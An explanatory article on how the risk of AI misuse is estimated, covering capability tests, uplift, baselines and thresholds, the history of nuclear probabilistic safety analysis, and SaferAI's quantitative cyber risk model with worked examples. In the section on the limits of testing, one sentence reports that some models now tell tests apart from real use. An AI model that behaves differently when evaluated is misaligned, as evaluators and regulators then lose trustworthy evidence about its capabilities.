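# How estimates of dangerous AI capabilities are made, checked and used in decisions

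## Why is the risk of AI misuse estimated instead of tested directly?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. They write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, operate other programs for users. Most of this use is harmless or beneficial, but someone who wants to break into a hospital's computer network or grow a dangerous pathogen can ask the same models for help. Researchers call this misuse. Estimating the risk of misuse means giving a figure, or at least a range, for how likely such harm is and how bad it would be. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, need some judgement of this risk before they release one, and governments need it when they write rules.

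*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, adopts a similar definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It infers from this definition that risk depends on more than the model itself, so it can change when the conditions of release change, even if the model stays the same.

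### What a test of a model measures

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score one model after another. Some scores are very high. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the software flaws planted by the organisers, without human help.

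Neither percentage measures the risk of an epidemic. For good virology advice to lead to one, someone has to want to cause an epidemic, choose to use the model, get past its safeguards, obtain equipment and regulated materials, do the laboratory work competently, and avoid detection throughout. The score is relevant to only some of these steps. Koessler and her co-authors therefore treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, since it leaves out factors such as how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that companies currently measure only the source of the risk.

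*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), a small study of AI models as assistants for cybersecurity work, found that frontier models complied with most requests and answered with moderate accuracy. It still rated this use as only a moderate risk, because the help gave attackers limited operational advantages and limited scope for damage. That rating is a judgement about the models of that time and could be disputed, but doing so would require arguments about attackers and what they gain, since test scores alone cannot settle the matter. Conversely, a mediocre model that thousands of fraudsters use every day could do more damage than a brilliant one that few criminals use.

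Test scores can also mislead. A model trained on the test questions will score too high. Many tests also measure isolated skills, whereas a real attack takes a long sequence of steps. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but then failed to solve a single challenge in a professional one, so judging its ability from either event alone would have been badly misleading. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that even when the tests are sound, developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a wider model of risk.

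### Why nobody can run the experiment

Researchers are not allowed to test AI misuse the way they would test a drug, by giving the model to one group of would-be attackers, withholding it from another, and counting the attacks. A study of AI help with weapons development could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could give useful information to people who would misuse it. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have AI help with people who do not. These uplift trials are the closest thing to direct evidence, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that performance on a substitute task does not always carry over to the task of real concern. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory also don't have to avoid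 being caught by the police, as real attackers would.

Waiting and counting real attacks hardly works as a way to measure the risk of the worst events, because they are so rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and AI doubles that to 2%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without AI and about 82% with it, so ten quiet years would barely help anyone tell whether AI had raised the risk. Murray and colleagues note that for biological weapons, the lack of past attacks does put an upper limit on the present risk. But it is weak evidence about whether the risk has changed recently.

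The total damage from cyberattacks is very uncertain, even though attacks are common and should therefore be easier to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. With an interval that wide, an AI effect of, say, 20% would be undetectable. Even when the counts rise, the cause is unclear, because attackers may be using AI or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks.

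The risk also changes over time, so a result from one year may not hold in the next. Attackers change their methods when they get new tools, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that a large study with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive much faster. Some models have also begun to distinguish tests from real use, which makes even straightforward tests harder to trust.

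Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but if policymakers wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Their survey places the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons at the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk. Estimation is an attempt to say something useful about that step before the data exist.

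### Baseline risk, marginal risk and uplift

The basic quantities are easiest to see in a case with nothing exotic in it. Imagine a town where thieves make 1,000 attempts a year to steal a bicycle. One attempt in ten succeeds, and the average bicycle is worth $300. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.10 × $300 = $30,000 a year.

Now somebody publishes a phone app that teaches people to open bicycle locks. The share of attempts that succeed rises from 10% to 15%, and 200 extra attempts a year come from people who would not have tried before. The expected loss becomes

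1,200 × 0.15 × $300 = $54,000 a year.

The baseline risk, without the new technology, is $30,000. The marginal risk, which the app adds, is $24,000. The number of attempts, the chance of success and the value of a bicycle are risk factors. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability, or in one of these factors, from using the technology. The app multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and the number of attempts by 1.2, so it multiplies the loss by 1.8. A capability evaluation of the app might be a workshop test in which it helps a tester open eight locks out of ten. That result is useful, but calculating the $24,000 also requires knowing how many thieves download the app and whether owners respond by buying better locks.

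Uplift is often confused with marginal risk. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that the model has created a new kind of attacker. That seems sensible, but the ratio is an incomplete measure of harm because it doesn't account for how many people will try or how much damage each success does. For this reason, Koessler and her co-authors want increases in risk expressed in absolute terms. They point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

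Deciding what belongs in the baseline is harder, and researchers disagree about it. If a free video had already taught the whole town to open locks, an app that taught the same thing would add almost nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters so that anyone can run a copy. On this view, a release has minimal marginal risk if it only repeats what existing tools and rival models already offer cheaply. The framework adds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

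*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against taking existing AI models as the baseline, because the total risk from all models could then grow exponentially even if each release seemed to add little. For example, if ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the expected loss by 5%, the loss ends up about 63% higher. Koessler and her co-authors fear that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

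Both comparisons are useful, but a figure for marginal risk means little unless its author names the baseline. Someone deciding whether to withhold a particular model needs to know what attackers could soon get elsewhere. Estimating how much danger AI has added overall requires a baseline that doesn't rise with every release, so Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI. Such attackers become harder to observe as more of them adopt the technology.

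### Two routes from evidence to a judgement

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds. A developer says in advance what level of ability would lead it to add safeguards, tests each new model against that level, and adds the safeguards if the model reaches it. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many attacks would follow. Developers can also use this method when tests are inconclusive. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

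Thresholds based on capabilities can neglect how likely harm is. Koessler and her co-authors found in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and much less how probable this was. A threshold set that way may be stricter than the danger warrants, and thresholds for different dangers may unintentionally sit at very different levels of risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can cross a threshold worded in terms of abilities without crossing one worded in terms of additional expected harm.

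Researchers can instead estimate the risk with a risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to a harm and gives each step a number or a range. The main terms in Murray and colleagues' version are how often attackers start a given type of attack, how likely they are to complete all its steps, and how much damage a successful attack causes. The result can then be compared with a risk threshold, which is the level of expected harm, or the probability of harm, above which the activity is considered unacceptable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method to cyberattacks, argues that expected harm gives regulators a more concrete basis for agreement than a description of abilities.

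Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

Both routes also involve elicitation, a word that researchers in this field use for two different activities. Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show its best performance in a test. Testers who allow too few attempts, too little computing time or poor software tools may see much less capability than a determined attacker would. This has reportedly happened with cyber capabilities, where outsiders built better supporting software around some models and got stronger results than the pre-release tests had shown. Expert elicitation means using a structured procedure to get numerical judgements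 from experts. Risk modellers use it because there is so little data on harm from AI, and it has a precedent in nuclear safety analysis. If testers have failed to bring out what a model can do, even excellent experts will be reasoning from a score that is too low.

### The case for numbers, and the case against

The main argument for putting numbers on risk is that readers can then check the assumptions. Two experts who both say that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime may appear to agree even if one has 10% in mind and the other a factor of ten. Once they write down a figure for each step, a reader can see where they disagree. Later data can also expose errors in the estimate. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If later statistics show nothing of the kind, somebody can go back and find the faulty assumption. This works better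 for common crimes than for rare catastrophes, which may not appear in the statistics for decades whether the risk model is right or not. A company that releases an AI model accepts some level of risk whether or not it estimates that risk, and without an estimate it does so implicitly.

However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a quantitative score can obscure uncertainty and look more exact than the evidence supports, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of danger or to allocate money. Giving a range instead of a single figure helps, but the range reflects only the uncertainty that experts have recognised and leaves out any type of attack that nobody thought to include. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the room for judgement to produce a conveniently low estimate with what Koessler and her co-authors call an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest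 using outside assessors, or separate assessors for separate steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

These objections apply mostly to the final figure and much less to laying out the chain. Anterola and colleagues applied the same basic formula to cyberattacks and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, they produced illustrative values, which they describe as priors that better evidence should replace. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too limited to support a number, so they gave none and used the formula to identify what evidence was missing.

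## What did nuclear safety analysis learn about estimating rare accidents?

In 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear power plants, and no accident at any of them had released a significant amount of radioactivity. This was reassuring, but it meant that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, could not estimate the rate of such accidents by counting them. Reactors of the type in use had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. Even at an alarming rate of one meltdown per 100 reactor-years, there would have been a 13% chance of seeing none in that time.

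The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, estimated how often a meltdown would happen by splitting it into smaller failures. Many of these had happened often enough to count, and the study calculated how frequently they would occur together. This method is called probabilistic safety analysis, or probabilistic risk assessment, and much of the current work on AI misuse borrows from it.

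### From a broken pipe to a release of radioactivity

The analysis starts with an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe. Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, so the fuel will melt unless an emergency system cools it. An event tree traces the possible courses of the accident after the break. At each safety system, the tree splits into a branch where the system works and one where it fails.

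Take an imaginary reactor whose pipes break once in 1,000 years on average. Emergency cooling fails after 1 break in 100. If it fails, the fuel melts, and the containment building around the reactor leaks in 1 case out of 10. If the building leaks, the water sprays that wash radioactive particles out of the air fail in 1 case out of 10. These three branching points give four possible outcomes:

| Emergency cooling | Containment building | Sprays | Outcome | Events per million reactor-years |
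|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | – | – | No core damage | 990 |
| Fails | Holds | – | Core damage, little release | 9 |
| Fails | Leaks | Work | Core damage, moderate release | 0.9 |
| Fails | Leaks | Fail | Core damage, large release | 0.1 |

The last three rows add up to 10 core damage events per million reactor-years, or one per 100,000. Analysts repeat this calculation for every other initiating event they can think of, then add all the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

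Nobody has watched emergency cooling fail hundreds of times, so the figure of 1 in 100 has to come from somewhere else. Analysts get it from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a whole system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a single valve through which all the water flows. The system fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail. If the valve sticks 0.75% of the time and each pump fails 5% of the time, the chance of failure is about

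0.75% + (5% × 5%) = 1%.

Multiplying 5% by 5% assumes that the pumps fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that 2% of the time, a maintenance crew has disabled both pumps by making the same mistake on each. Each pump still fails 5% of the time, so its own record is no different. But both pumps now fail together about 2.1% of the time instead of 0.25%, and core damage becomes almost three times as frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An estimate that leaves out such failures can make a plant with plenty of backup equipment look much safer than it is.

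The final step is to estimate the consequences of each release. WASH-1400 calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and number of people exposed.

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the method a general definition of risk in 1981. They reduced it to three questions, according to Bartel's (2016) history for the NRC, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each row of the table above answers all three for one scenario. The full list of scenarios contains information that an average loses. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in a million years and one that kills one person every thousand years both cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year, but a government would be unlikely to prepare for them in the same way.

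### Two decades of failed attempts

For most of the early nuclear era, US regulators judged safety without calculating probabilities. Designers listed "credible" accidents, such as a loss of outside electric power, and had to show that the plant could cope with each one. A meteor strike was possible but did not count as credible. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* sums up this philosophy as three Ds: design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines a "deterministic" approach as assessing safety without considering how probable or frequent an event is.

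Early attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster had little success. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, which ran reactors for the weapons programme, proposed estimating it from the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that could lead to one. According to Bartel, the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic figures, because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. When the government prepared a 1957 report on the consequences of a major accident, some experts refused to give any probability because they thought doing so would encourage the belief that such probabilities could be known.

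A contractor's estimates for an update in 1965 ranged from one catastrophic accident in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recognised that these estimates were far too optimistic and that common-cause failures were a large part of the problem. They never published the update.

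### What the 1975 study found, and what its reviewers rejected

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led WASH-1400, which took three years and involved 60 people. His team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The results showed engineers that small leaks contributed more to the danger than a sudden break in a large pipe, which designers had worried about most. The team also found that accidents were more likely than the industry had believed, but that most of them would do less harm.

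The executive summary attracted much more attention than these findings. It compared the risks of reactors with those of fires, plane crashes and earthquakes. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with at least 1,000 deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. Critics said its authors had overstated what they knew, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

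Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but could not tell whether its estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

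The reviewers could not tell whether WASH-1400's estimate was too high or too low because they had found errors in both directions. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both kinds of error. It damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety, so a single cause affected many systems at once. The reviewers thought that WASH-1400 handled such common-cause failures inadequately, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed. These weaknesses would make the estimate too low. But the operators at Browns Ferry also improvised repairs to the systems they needed for a safe shutdown, and WASH-1400 gave no credit for such improvisation. This omission would make the estimate too high.

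Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no event tree can be complete, so analysts can at best give reasonable assurance that what they left out is small. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the group's conclusions with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed with them about the numbers. It argued that the 1975 results were most likely pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. That limit is hard to justify when the list of possible accidents may be incomplete.

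In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The same policy statement supported wider use of the study's method, although newspapers reported it as a repudiation of the study. Staff could rank accident sequences and compare designs if the cases were similar enough and they took the reviewers' criticisms into account, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision. When they compared nuclear risk with other risks, they also had to note how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below anything experience has shown.

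The NRC had good reason to trust comparisons of risk more than estimates of total risk. If analysts underestimate pump failures by a factor of three in two similar designs, both risk estimates will be too low, but the safer design will still look safer.

### Three Mile Island and the second attempt

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and the cooling water slowly escaped. The operators, misled by their instruments, switched off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and had expected the containment building to hold back most of the radioactivity, which it did. But the team had not foreseen this sequence of events, and had studied a plant with a different design.

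The accident revived interest in the method, and official inquiries called for more use of it. NRC historian Thomas Wellock argues in the agency's one-page account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that analysts did better work once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. AI developers who estimate the risk of their own products face similar pressure to show that those products are safe.

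In December 1990 the NRC published *Severe Accident Risks*, known as NUREG-1150, which assessed five plants. The project team had learned from the criticism of 1978. They released a draft in 1987, substantially changed the analysis and the report in response to comments, and put a second draft through two peer reviews. They also took more care over expert judgement, which analysts need where data are lacking. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles, which include choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting the results completely. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes this formal procedure as one of the project's major contributions. According to Bartel, the results were similar to those of 1975 but showed the plants to be safer.

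The NRC also came to use a benchmark of less than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, or less than one per century for 100 reactors. The 1975 estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years would meet this benchmark by a factor of two, but its stated uncertainty was a factor of five. A plant whose central estimate is just below the benchmark may therefore actually be well above it.

### How the predictions compare with the record

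Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group and later directed the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the accident frequencies in WASH-1400 were "more or less right" and that the study had missed no important accident sequences. He is well placed to judge, but this is a retrospective opinion, not a statistical test.

The American record alone can't show whether the core-melt rate estimated in 1975 was right. Suppose that about 100 reactors ran for 40 years, which makes 4,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the expected number of core melts was 0.2, and the chance of exactly one was about 16%. At a rate ten times higher, the expected number was two, and the chance of exactly one was about 27%. The single melt at Three Mile Island is compatible with either rate and, if anything, fits the higher one slightly better. Plants also changed after the accident, so the risk wasn't constant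 over the 40 years.

Several reactors can also fail from a single cause. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. An analyst who assumed that reactors fail independently would consider three meltdowns at one site almost impossible. Whether the meltdowns count as one event or three also makes a large difference to any accident frequency calculated from the historical record.

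The method was arguably better at finding weak points than at estimating total risk. It drew attention to small leaks before the Three Mile Island accident, and it showed that losing all electric power at a plant was a serious danger, although the NRC didn't issue a rule about power loss until 1988. Neither finding depended on an accurate estimate of the total risk.

### Where the comparison with AI misuse breaks down

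The structure of the calculation carries over easily to AI. In the risk models that Murray and colleagues propose, attempted attacks replace initiating events, the steps of an attack replace safety systems, and the damage from a successful attack replaces a radioactive release.

The data for estimating the risk of AI-assisted attacks are much worse than the data for nuclear accidents. Pumps and valves of the same kind operate in many nuclear plants, and engineers record their failures. A plant also keeps roughly the same design for decades, so data from one year still apply in the next. There is no comparable record of how often criminals with AI help fail at each step of an attack, because many attempts go unnoticed and the tools change within months.

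An even deeper difference is that attackers choose what to do. Reinforcing a valve does not make the pump beside it fail more often, but blocking one method of attack can lead attackers to try another. Suppose that 100 attacks a year target a group of companies. Half use fake emails, which succeed 20% of the time, and half exploit software flaws, which succeeds 10% of the time, so 15 attacks succeed. A test then shows that an AI model triples the success rate of the second method to 30%. If the attackers carry on as before, 25 attacks will succeed. If they all switch to exploiting flaws, and their success attracts enough newcomers to double the number of these attacks, 60 will succeed. From the same test result, successful attacks rise by two thirds in the first case and quadruple in the second. Defenders could cancel much of either increase by repairing flaws faster.

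An analyst can add attackers' reactions to defenses to a risk model, but then has to estimate them without failure records. These reactions also make ranking, the method the NRC trusted most in 1979, less useful. A ranking of attack routes may be correct at first but out of date once defenders act on it, because attackers will move to a route further down the list.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into parts in this way, and its developers keep changing it by further training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

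This objection matters most when the AI system itself goes wrong, for example by pursuing a goal its developers never intended. For misuse by people, testers can measure how often a model helps with a given task without understanding its internals, much as an engineer can test a pump without knowing the chemistry of its metal. The lack of data on attackers is then a bigger obstacle than not knowing how the model works inside.

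### Two ways of adapting the method

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the probabilistic approach but avoid false precision. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for the system. Assessors look for harms that might follow from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, so that they don't cover only the dangers that are already widely discussed. This should reduce the problem of completeness but can't eliminate it.

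A broad range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply ranges together. Suppose three successive steps of an attack each have a probability between 1% and 10%. The chance of completing all three is then between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the errors at the three steps are unrelated, some will partly cancel out, and a plausible range is roughly fiftyfold instead of a thousandfold. But if the assessors are wrong about something that affects every step, such as the attackers' skill, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction, as with the two badly maintained pumps, and the true probability may lie near one end of the full range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

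Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed wider use of probabilistic analysis in 1995 on the condition that it complemented the deterministic rules. The guarantees limit the damage if an estimate is wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment building held back the radioactivity, and this didn't depend on anyone having correctly estimated the chance of a meltdown.

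AI developers can't currently offer much of this kind. Engineers design a reactor from known physical principles, whereas developers train a model on data without fully knowing how it works, so they can rarely guarantee that it will never behave in a particular way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Such proofs could eventually supply the missing half of the nuclear approach, but they would protect only partially against misuse, because an attacker could use a different model. For now, anyone who approves a release mainly because the estimated risk is low is relying on that estimate more heavily than the NRC allowed its staff to rely on such estimates in 1979, and with much less data to support it.

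## How is an attack scenario turned into a number?

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed procedures for estimating harm from AI misuse. Murray and colleagues, who describe it, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with one type of attacker, target and method.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario by breaking it into risk factors.
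3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable things, such as benchmark scores, that help to show how much AI changes each factor.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the factors into an estimate of the total harm, with a range.

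Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they also intend it for biological weapons and some other dangers. The final calculation is little more than multiplication, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to multiply and where to get the inputs.

### Choosing scenarios and setting the baseline

SaferAI classifies attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining these levels with lists of critical industries and common attack methods gives 560 possible scenarios, too many to model in detail. Murray and colleagues remove implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence company, and favour types of attack that have been common in the past. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ends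 up with nine scenarios.

SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so an average over the nine would be a poor guide to cybercrime as a whole. It also favoured familiar attacks, which leaves out those that AI might make possible for the first time. Experts suggested to SaferAI, for example, that AI agents might one day attack self-driving cars with self-spreading programs. Murray and colleagues argue that such new attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be right, but the argument weakens the longer people use the same risk model.

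The baseline figures come from incident reports, government agencies, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before attackers used AI widely. These sources are a poor measure of how often attacks succeed, because attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations or never notice them.

An expert reviews each baseline. In a small test of this review, SaferAI changed three of twelve probabilities and then showed all twelve to one expert. He objected to all three changed values. For the step in which attackers run their own software on the victim's computers, SaferAI had raised its estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false.

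### The risk equation

For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success.

This is the earlier calculation for bicycle thieves with the number of attempts split into two factors. Murray and colleagues split it because AI could increase the number of attacks both by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried and by letting existing attackers work faster.

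The figures in this example are imaginary. Criminals attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A successful attack takes five steps: getting into the company's network, running their own software there, gaining administrator access, spreading to other computers and encrypting the files. Attackers who reach any given step complete it 55% of the time without AI and 60.5% of the time with it, a relative increase of 10%.

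| Risk factor (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Probability of completing all five steps | 0.050 | 0.081 | 1.61 |
| Damage per success | $0.20 million | $0.25 million | 1.25 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $29 million | 2.90 |

The marginal risk is about $19 million a year. No single input rises by more than a quarter, but the expected loss almost triples. Someone who looked only at the first step, where 55% becomes 60.5%, might reasonably conclude that AI made little difference.

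### Breaking an attack into steps

SaferAI lists the steps of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or obtaining passwords. A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. Murray and colleagues also leave out steps that would count an obstacle twice. For example, if the chance of running malicious software already accounts for antivirus programs catching it, a separate step for evading detection would make the attack look harder than it is.

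In the example, the 5% comes from multiplying five probabilities of 0.55 together. This is correct only because each 0.55 is a conditional probability, the chance that attackers complete a step once they have completed the previous ones. Suppose that half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who complete any step 90% of the time, and half come from novices, who complete it 10% of the time. Half of all attempts get past the first step. Skilled attackers make 90% of those attempts, so 82% of them also get past the second step. The chance of completing both steps is therefore 50% × 82% = 41%. Using the overall rate of 50% for both steps would give only 25%.

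SaferAI therefore asks experts to imagine attackers who have just completed the previous step. These attackers must have completed every earlier step too, so the experts don't have to consider each one separately. They must still remember that the attackers who get this far are more capable than those who started.

Attackers sometimes have more than one way to complete a step, and SaferAI uses three rules to combine the possibilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fake email gets an attacker into a network 40% of the time and a flaw in the company's software does so 25% of the time.

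- AND applies if the attacker needs both to work. The chance is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.
- OR applies if either is enough and the attacker can try both. The attacker fails only if both fail, so the chance is 1 − (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.55.
- CHOICE applies if either is enough but the attacker can try only one. If attackers pick each method half the time, the chance is the average, 0.325.

Murray and colleagues illustrate CHOICE with an attacker who can smuggle data out through a hidden network connection or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick. Once the attacker has started with one, the risk of exposure rules out the other.

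Like the first calculation for the two reactor pumps, the AND and OR results assume independence. If careless companies are vulnerable to both methods and careful ones to neither, the chance that both work is higher than 10%, and the chance that at least one works is lower than 55%. Assuming independence can therefore make an attack look too hard under the AND rule and too easy under the OR rule.

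A risk model can also include what statisticians call a leak term, an allowance for routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first version simple. This makes the estimated chance of success too low, by an amount that is hard to judge.

SaferAI draws the whole structure as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. The network starts with the AI model's benchmark scores, which have arrows to the factors they affect. An analyst can enter a higher score and see how the number of attackers, the success of each step and the total loss change. The network could also include shared causes, such as an attacker's general skill, as points with arrows to several steps. In the cyber models, SaferAI mostly relied on conditional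 estimates and the shared benchmark scores instead. These were enough to calculate the chance of a complete attack but not, for example, how success at one step changes the odds at a much later one.

### From single figures to distributions

An estimate that a step succeeds 55% of the time is uncertain, so SaferAI asks each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. It then fits a probability distribution to the answers, a curve showing how plausible each value is.

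For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution. It never goes below 0 or above 1, and it can lean to either side, which suits an expert who thinks that a step probably succeeds 90% of the time but might succeed much less often. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its average is

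(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6.

If an attack would most likely cause $150,000 in damage but could cause anything from $50,000 to $550,000, the average is $200,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that experts who give a best guess tend to give the most likely value. Using $150,000 in the risk equation would understate the expected loss by a quarter.

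Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. One draw might have 80 actors, 9 attempts each, a 4% chance of success and $150,000 of damage per success, which gives $4.3 million. The next might have 130 actors, 12 attempts each, a 6% chance and $300,000, which gives $28 million. After many draws, the analyst can calculate the average loss or the range that contains 90% of the results.

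Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert is a sensible precaution, because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to be unusually successful. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of their chance of success would lose this connection and make the final range too narrow.

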